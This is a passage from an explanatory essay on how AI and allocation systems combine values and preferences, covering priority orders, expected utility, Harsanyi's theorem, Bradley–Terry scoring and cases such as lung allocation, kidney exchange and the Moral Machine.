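|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| Common-sense | 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
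| Duty-based | 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Following the most likely theory, the judge would convict the defendant despite being 65% confident in theories that rank conviction last. If an option gets 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second, weighted by the judge's confidence in the theory, a retrial scores 1.34, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70. MacAskill prefers this method to majority-based ones partly because, with those, becoming more confident in a theory can lead to a choice that the theory ranks lower.

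Because the method uses the Borda rule, its result can depend on which options are listed. In later work with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, MacAskill addresses this by weighting the options themselves, so that splitting one into several similar versions does not change the result. The designer must then decide how similar the options are. MacAskill recommends the Borda rule only when theories provide nothing but rankings, because it would discard any information about how much better one option is than another.

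### When a tiny difference decides

The biggest problem with a strict priority order is that the smallest difference in a higher value outweighs any amount of a lower one. If treatment scored 0.001 for life instead of 10, and the alternative relieved a million people's severe pain instead of giving them chocolates, Gervois and colleagues' rule would still choose treatment. The rule uses only the order of the scores on each value, so it cannot distinguish this case from the original one. Uncertainty makes the problem worse because even a small chance of violating a higher duty can override everything ranked below it.

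Precise measurement also makes the lower values almost irrelevant. If an agent measures life expectancy to the second, two options will hardly ever tie, so it will rarely consider pleasure, privacy or fairness. The aircraft system partly avoids this by recording only whether a plan violates a concern, which makes ties common. But this means it ignores the difference between one casualty and many.

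Arrow's theorem explains why this problem is hard to avoid with rankings alone. Suppose each value gives one ranking of the options, as each voter does in an election. If the agent's rule meets Arrow's other conditions, one value must be a dictator, meaning that its strict ranking always prevails. Many people would accept giving human life this priority over comfort, even though they would reject a dictator in an election. They would be less likely to accept it if a few extra seconds of life were enough to override any amount of comfort.

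Designers can easily overlook such a conflict, as happened with a real smart home program that Dennis and Fisher describe. The program followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. During a fire at night, it had to turn on the lights so that people could see their way out. Its designers had given the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. The total was positive, but the lights were a bad means to a good end, so the program did not evacuate people. The designers had not foreseen this and initially could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher conclude that even if the people affected approve a system's values, it may not behave as they want.

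### Thresholds, bands and judgement

A natural response is to ignore small differences. For example, a medical agent could rank survival above comfort but ignore survival differences of less than four weeks.

| Treatment | Survival | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| P | 52 weeks | 1 |
| Q | 49 weeks | 2 |
| R | 46 weeks | 3 |

The agent prefers Q to P and R to Q, because in each case the preferred option is more comfortable and shortens survival by only three weeks. But R shortens survival by six weeks compared with P, so the agent prefers P to R, and its preferences form a cycle.

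A fixed standard avoids the cycle. In a rulebook, the rule about keeping clear of obstacles can give a score of zero to any path that leaves enough room, so these paths tie and lower-ranked rules decide between them. This works well when more of the higher value hardly matters beyond a certain level. Below that level, however, a centimetre of extra room still takes priority over every lower-ranked rule. Censi and colleagues suggest learning the required distance from local driving data, which is sensible for clearance but less so for deciding how much risk to a pedestrian is too much.

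A designer can also put several rules in the same priority band and add up their violations using weights. In another of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car had to change lanes near a junction. The planner added a penalty for changing lanes too late to a constant times a penalty for sharp turning, and different constants produced different paths. Bands allow trade-offs where people find them acceptable and keep strict priority elsewhere. But the weights are cardinal information, because they specify how much of one violation is as bad as a given amount of another. Strict priority also remains a problem between bands, since a slight violation in a higher band still outweighs any violation in a lower one, however large.

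Others would replace the fixed order with judgement. The aircraft's concerns are based on the work of W. D. Ross, who in 1930 proposed a list of duties instead of a single absolute principle. Ross thought that the circumstances determine which duty prevails, so a fixed ranking leaves out an important part of his theory. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) notes that strict rules can produce unacceptable results or provide no answer in unforeseen situations. It cites Aristotle's view that a good judge needs equity, the ability to correct or supplement a rule in such cases. An agent might start with simple rules and gradually learn when to trust its own estimates of benefits and drawbacks.

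An agent using judgement could have saved the people in the smart home. But judgement is much harder to check than a ranking, and its flexibility allows bad exceptions as well as good ones. It also still requires comparing amounts. If an agent's judgements are consistent, an observer can estimate how much of one value it will give up for another, so it has something like weights even if nobody wrote them down. It may be better to make these trade-offs explicit. GenEth, a system that Dennis and Slavkovik describe, learns from ethicists how to compare options scored on several duties, and can explain that it accepted a loss of privacy for a gain in safety.

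### From classes to points in organ allocation

In March 2023 the United States began allocating donated lungs by weighted points instead of ordered classes. Before then, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the national rules, sorted candidates into classes by age group, blood type and distance, and compared their medical scores only within a class. For lungs from adult donors, candidates within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital generally came first. A patient close to death just outside that circle therefore ranked below adults inside it who could have waited.

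Each candidate now receives a score out of 100.

| Consideration | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 |
| Blood type, height or immune factors that make a match harder to find | 15 |
| Ease of transporting the lungs | 10 |
| Having previously donated an organ | 5 |

Distance can now lower a patient's score by at most 10 points, and greater urgency can outweigh that loss. The system also avoids the chocolate problem. Small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a large benefit to one, because each consideration has a maximum and the points describe one candidate. Some strict priorities remain, since a patient must still be medically compatible with the lungs to receive them.

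Assigning points means putting numbers on value judgements that the classes did not quantify, such as how much being a child should count compared with being close to death. The points can also be wrong. Soon after the change, patients with blood type O, who can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, were getting fewer transplants than intended. The network gave them more points in September 2023. It could correct the error without redesigning the whole order, but only because it was monitoring the results.

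The network plans to extend the approach to other organs and has asked the public to compare priorities for kidneys. Through 2025, however, it had adopted the approach only for lungs. Adult heart patients were still divided into six classes of urgency, and kidney patients were divided into classes and ranked by points within each.

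## Choosing when outcomes are uncertain

The points for lung transplants depend on forecasts of who will die and who will survive, and most medical decisions involve similar uncertainty. Suppose Ann and Ben are ill, and each ranks a cure above staying stable and staying stable above death. Without surgery, they will certainly stay stable. For each of them, surgery has a 70% chance of a cure and a 30% chance of death.

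Their ranking is not enough to decide whether to operate, because it does not show how close stability is to a cure in value. With utilities, an agent could compare the options by expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

| | Cure | Stability | Death | Expected utility of operating | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | Stability |
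| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | Operation |

An agent that knows only how Ann and Ben rank the three outcomes has the same information about both, so it must give them the same advice.

### Getting utilities from a ranking of lotteries

The utilities 0.9 and 0.5 can come from a ranking, as long as it covers lotteries as well as certain outcomes. We could ask Ann how likely a cure would have to be for her to consider the operation exactly as good as staying stable. If her answer is 90%, her utility for stability is 0.9 on a scale where death is 0 and a cure is 1. She doesn't have to name a figure, because seven questions about which of two options she prefers, each halving the remaining range, locate it to within one percentage point.

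John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that this method works for any ranking of lotteries that meets certain conditions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give four:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
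- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then mixing the same chance of some other lottery into each of them leaves A's mixture better than B's.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is better than B, and another is worse than B.

If a ranking of lotteries meets these axioms, each outcome can be assigned a utility so that the lotteries rank in order of expected utility. The ranking determines these utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, so they are cardinal.

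The averages come from substituting one lottery for another. Suppose a drug gives Ann a 50% chance of a cure and a 50% chance of staying stable. She considers staying stable as good as a 90% chance of a cure and a 10% chance of death, so we can substitute that lottery for it. The drug is then as good as a 95% chance of a cure and a 5% chance of death, which gives it a utility of 0.95, the average of 1 for a cure and 0.9 for staying stable.

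The scale can include outcomes worse than death. If death is 0 and a cure is 1, and Ann thinks death is exactly as good as a 20% chance of a cure and an 80% chance of permanent agony, then agony has a utility of −0.25.

The numbers therefore summarise a ranking of lotteries, and nobody has to measure them separately. Once an agent knows Ann's figure for stability, it can rank every lottery over cure, stability and death on her behalf. Researchers fit utilities to language models' choices in a similar way.

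But a person's answers may not form a consistent ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people respond to how a question is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Ann might give one figure if a doctor tells her the operation's survival rate and another if the doctor tells her its death rate. The method also leaves Ann and Ben on separate scales, so it does not show which of them would gain more from a cure.

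### Rules that use only the order of outcomes

A designer who distrusts cardinal utilities could look for a rule that handles risk without them. Han (2014) discusses several such rules in *A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty*.

The most cautious rule is stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it offers at least as high a chance of a result that good or better, and for some outcome a higher chance. An operation with an 80% chance of a cure and a 20% chance of death dominates Ann's and Ben's operation. This judgement holds for every set of utilities that fits the ranking, so an agent can rely on it without knowing the utilities.

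Dominance does not settle the original choice. Operating offers a higher chance of a cure (70% against 0%), but not operating offers a higher chance of at least staying stable (100% against 70%). Han expects that dominance will not settle most real choices either.

Other rules do give an answer, but only by ignoring part of the lottery.

| Rule | Choice for both patients | What the rule ignores |
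|---|---|---|
| Maximin: compare the worst possible outcomes | Stability | How likely the worst outcome is, and everything better than it |
| Median: compare the middle outcomes | Operation | How bad the worse half of the lottery is, and how good the better half is |
| Optimist: maximise the chance of a cure | Operation | The difference between stability and death |
| Pessimist: minimise the chance of death | Stability | The difference between a cure and stability |

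Maximin would reject the operation even if the risk of death were one in a million. Rawls nevertheless thought people would use maximin to choose principles for society if they did not know which position they would occupy. Greaves contrasts this, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, with the approach of Harsanyi, who imagined each person having an equal chance of being anyone. Because he assumed that people maximise expected utility, Harsanyi concluded that they would choose by the sum of utilities instead.

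The median rule errs in the opposite direction, treating a 51% chance of a cure and a 49% chance of death as no worse than a certain cure. Han observes that the median is also arbitrary, since one could just as well compare the outcomes a tenth of the way up from the worst. That version would favor stability here.

The optimist and pessimist rules each need a threshold. With the thresholds in the table, the optimist rule gives the same answers as expected utility does when stability is set at 0, and the pessimist rule gives the same answers as expected utility does when stability is set at 1. A designer who adopts either rule therefore sets a value for stability without asking the patient.

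Han also tried comparing two distributions point by point and choosing the one that wins at most points, and found that this can produce a cycle. Suppose outcomes run from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). Treatment A is equally likely to lead to 3, 5 or 7, treatment B to 2, 4 or 9, and treatment C to 1, 6 or 8. If we compare worst with worst, middle with middle and best with best, A beats B in two of the three comparisons, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two.

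### A one-in-a-billion risk to life

A strict priority order handles very small risks badly. Suppose an agent ranks avoiding risk to life above relieving pain, and must decide whether to send a van with painkillers to 10,000 patients. The trip adds a one-in-a-billion chance that someone dies in a road accident. The agent must leave all 10,000 in pain, although a thousand years of daily trips would cause only about 0.0004 deaths on average. Almost anything an agent does changes someone's risk of death slightly, so pain would hardly ever affect its decisions.

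This order violates continuity. Relief is better than pain, and pain is better than death, so continuity requires that some risk of death be small enough to accept for relief. Under the priority order, no risk is small enough, so no ordinary set of utilities can represent that order.

A designer could tell the agent to ignore any risk of death below one in a million. But if a million copies of the agent each take a risk half that size every day, they will cause a death every two days on average, even though each decision passes the test. A limit on total risk would prevent this. The designer would then have to decide how much risk to life the relief of pain is worth, which is the kind of trade-off that a strict priority order was supposed to avoid.

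### Harsanyi's theorem

So far each lottery has affected one patient. Harsanyi asked how an agent should rank lotteries that affect several people. He assumed that each person's ranking and the agent's ranking satisfy the axioms. He also assumed that if everyone considers two lotteries equally good, the agent must too.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with two people who receive fruit, and the same steps work for Ann and Ben. We set the agent's utility at 1 if both are cured and 0 if both die. Let *w* be its utility if Ann is cured and Ben dies, and *v* its utility if Ben is cured and Ann dies. We want to find *x*, its utility if both stay stable.

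1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, either both stay stable or both die. In the other, one person stays stable and the other dies, and the coin decides which. Each person has a 50% chance of stability and a 50% chance of death either way, so both are indifferent and the agent must be too. It follows that *x* equals the agent's utility for "Ann stable, Ben dead" plus its utility for "Ann dead, Ben stable".
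2. Ann considers stability as good as a 90% chance of a cure. If Ben dies in any case, the choice between these makes no difference to him, so the agent must agree with Ann. Its utility for "Ann stable, Ben dead" is therefore 0.9*w*.
3. By the same reasoning, its utility for "Ann dead, Ben stable" is 0.5*v*.
4. Adding these gives *x* = 0.9*w* + 0.5*v*.

The same argument applies to other outcomes and to more people, so the agent must always rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that some weights could be zero or negative if the agent respects only unanimous indifference. For all the weights to be positive, the agent must also prefer any lottery that is better for someone and worse for no one.

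The argument based on comparable differences in utility also leads to a sum, but here the sum comes from the way probabilities combine, and we have not yet compared Ann's utility with Ben's.

### Choosing the weights

Without such a comparison, the weights are undetermined. Suppose both patients are stable and the agent has one dose of a drug that is certain to cure whoever takes it. Giving it to Ann adds 0.1*w*, and giving it to Ben adds 0.5*v*. Two agents can satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions and still choose differently. An agent with equal weights gives the dose to Ben, while one with *w* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.1 gives it to Ann, because 0.09 is more than 0.05.

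Equal weights also have no definite meaning until someone fixes the utility scales. If we measured Ann's utilities from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, giving them a tenth of the old weight would produce the same decisions. d'Aspremont and Gevers say that Harsanyi's model provides no guidance on which scales to use.

Philosophers disagree about what this implies. John Broome held that the theorem presupposes comparisons between people, while Richard Jeffrey held that one can derive such comparisons from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Nebel, who argues that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them. Harsanyi himself thought that a rational and impartial person must act as if making these comparisons, even without the facts to support them.

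Comparing levels of well-being can supply the weights. Suppose Ann and Ben would be equally well off if cured and equally badly off if dead. An impartial agent should not care which of them is cured if the other dies, so *w* and *v* must be equal. But applying this kind of impartiality at every level of well-being implies that everyone must have the same attitude to risks in well-being, a consequence Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call incredible. Ann and Ben could then disagree about the operation only if being stable were better for Ann than for Ben, not because Ann was more cautious.

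The earlier convention of setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, then weighting everyone equally, doesn't require comparing people's utility levels. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, show that this is the only method of ranking lotteries that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The method treats two people with the same preferences alike, and its result doesn't depend on which scale each person started with.

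The result depends on which outcomes are on the list. If the list includes death, Ben gains 0.5 from the dose and Ann gains 0.1, so Ben gets it. If neither patient can die, stability becomes the worst outcome for both, so each gains 1 from the dose and the agent has no reason to prefer either patient. This dependence on the list violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Dhillon and Mertens accept the violation, arguing that evidence of how strongly someone prefers one option to another must come from comparisons with other options.

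The method is at least less sensitive to near-duplicates than the Borda rule. In the earlier example with five residents, adding a slightly later version of bus route Y made Y win under Borda. Suppose each resident thinks the gap between Y and the later bus is 5% of the gap between their best and worst routes. On scales from 0 to 1, X then gets 3 points and Y gets 2.15, so X still wins.

A more serious objection is that one person's range may matter more than another's, as in the earlier case of cheap food and caviar. If the worst that can happen to Ann is a mild headache and the worst that can happen to Ben is agony, relief from either counts as a gain of 1 after scaling. A designer could reduce this problem by using the same wide range of outcomes for everyone, from excellent health to agony, but Ann and Ben would then have to judge lotteries over outcomes they will never face.

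### What the utilities measure

Even with suitable weights, the agent may not be adding up well-being. Ann's 0.9 could mean that stability is almost as good for her as a cure, or that she is afraid of surgery. If her figure reflects caution, the agent gives the dose to Ben partly because Ann dislikes risk, even though the dose involves none.

Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", because utilitarians want to maximise total well-being and nothing in the axioms shows that utilities inferred from lotteries measure it. John Weymark developed the objection formally. His summary in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) is that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal, but Harsanyi's conclusion requires cardinal utility. The axioms describe only a ranking of lotteries, and one could represent that ranking by the squares of the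 expected utilities, as long as none is negative. The numbers representing the agent's ranking would then no longer be a weighted sum of the individuals' numbers.

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. The agent prefers two people at 5 each to one at 10 and one at 0, because the square roots add up to 4.47 in the first case and 3.16 in the second, although total well-being is 10 in both. The agent satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions but is a prioritarian, not a utilitarian. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the theorem does establish a link between risk and inequality. If caution about one's own well-being is correct, so is extra concern for the worse off.

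A defender of Harsanyi could close the gap by assuming that a lottery is exactly as good for someone as getting its expected well-being for certain. Broome finds this implausible at first sight, because a coin toss that would double someone's well-being or wipe it out would then be as good for them as keeping what they have.

Greaves gives a different defence, arguing that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice as big" could refer to length, area or volume. Similarly, people could tell which life was better without any settled meaning for "twice as good". Harsanyi supplied one, so on this view there was no independent quantity for him to get wrong. The defence is less convincing if one thinks, like Sen, that introspection already shows how large some differences in well-being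 are.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen without redefining well-being. They imagine an observer who ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being, measured without reference to risk. If this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries while obeying the axioms and respecting unanimity, Harsanyi's theorem applies, so the ranking must also fit a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They prove that, if people's well-being varies independently enough, both sums can fit the ranking only if each person's utility increases linearly with their well-being. Any other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being.

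The proof would work just as well for an observer who began by adding the square roots of people's well-being. It would then show that utilities are a linear function of those square roots, so it gives a prioritarian no reason to become a utilitarian. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to have answered Sen, not to have established utilitarianism.

### Fair chances

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, attacked the assumption that the agent should obey the axioms. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate the objection with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who have equal claims to it. Many people think tossing a coin is better than simply picking one of them. But if giving the kidney to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, the independence axiom implies that tossing a coin is no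 better than simply picking one.

d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss a version with a third option, in which the coin decides whether both people benefit or neither does.

| | Heads: Ann | Heads: Ben | Tails: Ann | Tails: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann benefits for certain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The coin picks one person | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both benefit or neither does | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The expected total is 1 in every row, so a utilitarian agent is indifferent between them. Many people would rank the third row highest, because the two people always end up equal, and the second row above the first, because both people have a chance. An agent that judges each final outcome impartially and then averages over heads and tails cannot distinguish the first two rows, while one that works out each person's prospects and then combines them cannot distinguish the last two. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggested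 in 1997 that averaging the two methods could produce the full ranking.

Broome replies that the descriptions of the outcomes are incomplete because they don't distinguish missing out after a fair draw from missing out without ever having had a chance. An agent that lists these as separate outcomes can prefer the coin toss without breaking any axiom. Bradley and Stefánsson partly agree, but think this leaves open exactly how to redescribe the outcomes and whether one can do so without contradiction. In their own theory, people can value chances themselves, so a 50% chance of getting a kidney can be worth more than half the value of getting one.

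An agent that prefers a coin toss must also remember that it has tossed the coin. Otherwise, once the coin has picked Ann, the agent faces the original choice between giving her the kidney and tossing a coin, and it tosses again.

### Agents that reject the axioms

Some writers conclude that AI agents need not obey the axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that obeying them is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. It is not sufficient because the axioms leave open which preferences are acceptable, so an agent that wanted to harm as many people as possible could satisfy all four. They argue that it is not necessary because some agents with incomplete preferences cannot be exploited. They suggest building tools whose preferences are coherent within a particular task but do not fit one utility function across all tasks. For example, a clinic's scheduling agent would not need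 to rank missed appointments against outcomes unrelated to its task, such as a war.

A defender of the axioms can answer that an agent that doesn't follow them may undo its own plans, as the forgetful coin-tosser does. Memory prevents this in simple cases, but the agent's behaviour then depends on its history, which makes it harder to check than a list of utilities.

The axioms also assume that the agent knows the probabilities. According to *utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, Harsanyi's approach needs so much information about welfare and risk that we could not use it in most situations where we need ethics. Suppose the surgeon knows only that the operation's chance of success is between 60% and 80%. Ann should still decline the operation, because even 80% is below her 90%, and Ben should still have it, because even 60% is above his 50%. For Cal, whose figure is 70%, the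 answer depends on the true chance. An agent that accepts gaps in its ranking can advise Ann and Ben and tell Cal that the evidence does not settle the choice.

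## Collecting moral judgements as pairwise choices

Researchers who want an agent to follow public opinion on an ethical question usually ask people which of two options is better, and rarely ask about lotteries. Choosing between two options takes only a few seconds. Ann, Ben and Cal ranked bus routes by how the routes would affect them, but someone who says which of two strangers should get a kidney is giving a moral opinion. An agent that combines such opinions counts the strangers' gains and losses only as far as the respondents took them into account.

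### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives every option *i* a positive score *p*ᵢ. The probability that someone picks *i* over *j* is *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues illustrate the model with three patients in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). In their example, 100 people are asked about each pair, and 63 pick A over B, 72 pick A over C and 58 pick B over C. The best-fitting scores are 1 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C. Under the model, the probability of picking A over B is then 1/(1 + 0.57), or about 0.64.

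This method turns a set of choices into numerical scores. Only the ratios between the scores affect the probabilities, so doubling every score changes none of them. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences, which gives the same formula as the earlier model of people who answer less consistently when they are close to indifferent. Systems that learn from rankings therefore usually use numerical scores, as do most of the reward models among them that developers use to train language models.

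The scores may not measure what a designer wants, because the gap between them depends on how often people's answers differ. If 90 of 100 people pick a young patient over an old one, the young patient's score is nine times as high. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, warn that this does not make the young patient nine times as valuable to society. Those 90 people could pick the young patient even if all 100 thought the difference in value was small. If all 100 picked the young patient, no finite ratio would fit best, since a larger one would always fit better.

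### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

A kidney exchange helps patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. If Ann's donor suits Ben and Ben's donor suits Ann, the two patients can swap donors. Software searches a pool of patient-donor pairs for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and sometimes several sets tie. Freedman and colleagues tested whether public opinion could break the ties.

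They first asked 100 people online which patient features an allocation policy should and should not consider. Age came up most often, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the question had given age as an example. Behaviour that affects health came next, followed by general health. Another 289 people then compared eight fictional patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Everyone judged all 28 pairs, and they used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the 8,092 answers into one score for each type of patient. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank scored 1. The same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.24, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003.

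The scores could not reduce the number of transplants, because nobody had been asked to compare groups of different sizes. In 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. All types of patient found matches about equally often without the scores, but when the scores were used, the highest-scoring type found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest. Nearly all of the change was among hard-to-match pairs, such as those where the patient had blood type O.

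Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with equally spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the order the same, and the results hardly changed. They could have changed, because two sets of scores with the same order can lead to different choices. Suppose the software must choose between helping one patient of the highest type and one of the lowest, or two of the second-highest type. The mixed pair has the higher total under the original scores, by 1.003 to 0.47, but the two similar patients have the higher total under the equally spaced ones, by 1.998 to 1.993. Such conflicts made little difference in the simulations, so a ranking of patient types was enough for this task, but only because the software already followed a separate rule that more transplants are better.

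### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine website collected far more answers. It showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, each killing a different group. The victims could be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians could be crossing legally or illegally. The scenarios used 20 kinds of character, including a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a female doctor and a dog. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each.

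Their system models each person with 23 weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of victims. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features. The system combines the individual models into one by averaging everyone's weights. In an emergency, the car would choose the outcome with the highest score under the average weights, but only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it. Fioravanti and colleagues later built on this system.

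To test the averaging, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices with those of the Borda rule applied to the individual models' rankings. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore lost little, but the agreement does not show that the individual models were accurate. In a separate test with simulated voters, the learned models led to the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. The system was a proof of concept and did not affect real driving.

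Averaging can also leave a minority with no influence. Suppose 60% of people give a feature a weight of 1, 40% give it −1, and nobody cares about anything else. The average is 0.2, so the car sides with the majority every time. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose averaging the directions of people's lists of weights instead of the weights themselves. They prove that, if the options vary evenly in all directions, the resulting ranking agrees with each group on at least its share of pairs, so the 40% would get their way on at least 40%. But when two groups are exact opposites, the method achieves this by giving weight to differences that neither group cares about. In real data on cars, kidneys and food donations, people's weights were similar enough for the ordinary average to work well. It did worse when Baharav and colleagues selected groups that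 disagreed more.

Some people object to the questions themselves. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry concluded that, when an accident is unavoidable, a car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition. It said that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Many of the Moral Machine's dilemmas involve choosing between people who differ in the personal features the commission excluded, and visitors who agreed with the commission could not answer that age should not count. If they chose at random between an elderly man and a girl, the software would give age a weight near zero for them and then average that weight with everyone else's. This would weaken the overall preference for the young, but age would still affect the decision.

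### Sharing out donated food

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers each handled more than 100 donations on a busy day and often chose recipients for convenience, so 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year designing software with the people involved (*WeBuildAI*, 2019).

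The 23 participants were staff, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations, and 15 of them completed every individual session. They compared pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as distance from the donor, local poverty and time since the last donation. Software fitted weights to each person's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and then chose whichever model represented their beliefs better. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings into a list of recommendations for the dispatcher.

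This system models each participant with numerical weights but combines only the participants' rankings, so large weights give nobody extra influence. Averaging the weights, as the Moral Machine system does, gives more influence to people who answer more consistently, because the software assigns them larger weights.

On past donations, the software distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without hurting efficiency. Lee and colleagues defined equity as giving to recipients with greater need, and measured efficiency by the distance that food travels. Participants considered the software fair, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. The people who eat the food did not take part, partly because they knew little about how the charity operated and it had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests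 instead.

### Asking the same question again

Most surveys of this kind ask each question once, so a designer cannot tell whether people would give the same answer the next day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The study repeated six of the pairs, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their features. Researchers have since given kidney choices to language models too.

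The larger of two studies analysed answers from 52 people. On three easy pairs, they gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they departed from it 12% to 14% of the time. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. The unusual answers took longer, so carelessness does not seem to explain them. People also changed their answers more often when the Bradley–Terry scores fitted to their own answers were close, which suggests that they wavered when they found the two options nearly equal.

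The model predicts such wavering, but the study also shows a problem with combining everyone's answers before fitting scores. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years and had an elderly dependant, while the second would gain 20 years and had none. They also differed in waiting time, ability to work and weight. People chose the first patient 53% of the time. If everyone had been tossing a coin, each person's more common answer would have made up about 59% of their answers over 20 showings. The actual figure was 86%, so the even split came mostly from two groups with fairly firm, opposing views. A single set of Bradley–Terry scores rates the two patients as nearly equal whether people firmly disagree or are generally hesitant.

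Instability in people's answers also affects the models trained on them. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs on average, compared with 78% for models of different people. Models of a simulated person who always followed one fixed priority order agreed on 89%, so limited data explain much of the disagreement between models of the same person, but not all of it.

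A changed answer might also reflect a real change of mind, which an agent should perhaps follow. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues designed their study in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) around this problem. They described patients by eight features and repeated six scenarios within and between sessions. Someone who gives different answers within one session has probably not reconsidered their values, but a lasting change between sessions is harder to dismiss as noise. The repeated scenarios involved different numbers of trade-offs, so that some would be harder than others.

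### When people cannot decide

Keswani and colleagues also interviewed 20 people while they chose which patients should get a kidney. One participant had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had a dependant, and a patient who would live 20 more years and had none. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, searched the transcripts for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or discomfort with choosing, and found at least one in 18 of the 20 interviews. They also cite experiments by McElfresh and colleagues in which people often used an "undecided" option when it was available.

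Flanigan and Si model a person as having several values that may support different options, and they total the support for each option separately. If both totals are high and close together, the person is in conflict, as when a runaway trolley will hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers. If both are low, the person is indifferent, as when it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the totals, which is small in both cases. It therefore predicts nearly equal odds for the two options in each case, which doesn't show how much is at stake in the first.

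People who are undecided but must answer may not choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Flanigan and Si simulated three alternatives: choosing at random even when one side has slightly more support, following one's most important value, and favouring the candidate more like oneself. Software that assumed Bradley–Terry answers then estimated the person's weights with an error of 14% to 24% of the largest possible. On average, its decisions lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the difference in utility between the best and worst choices. In the worst case they lost 17% to 39%, with the largest loss when people favoured candidates like themselves.

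Letting people report indecision avoids these distortions and can speed up learning. With a moderate amount of indecision, software that accepted reports of conflict and indifference had an error of 0.014 after 100 questions, where the worst possible error is 2. The error was 0.16 with forced answers that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and 0.34 when undecided answers were discarded. It took about 25 questions to learn accurately, which is a realistic number for a survey. A single "undecided" option worked almost as well as separate options for conflict and indifference.

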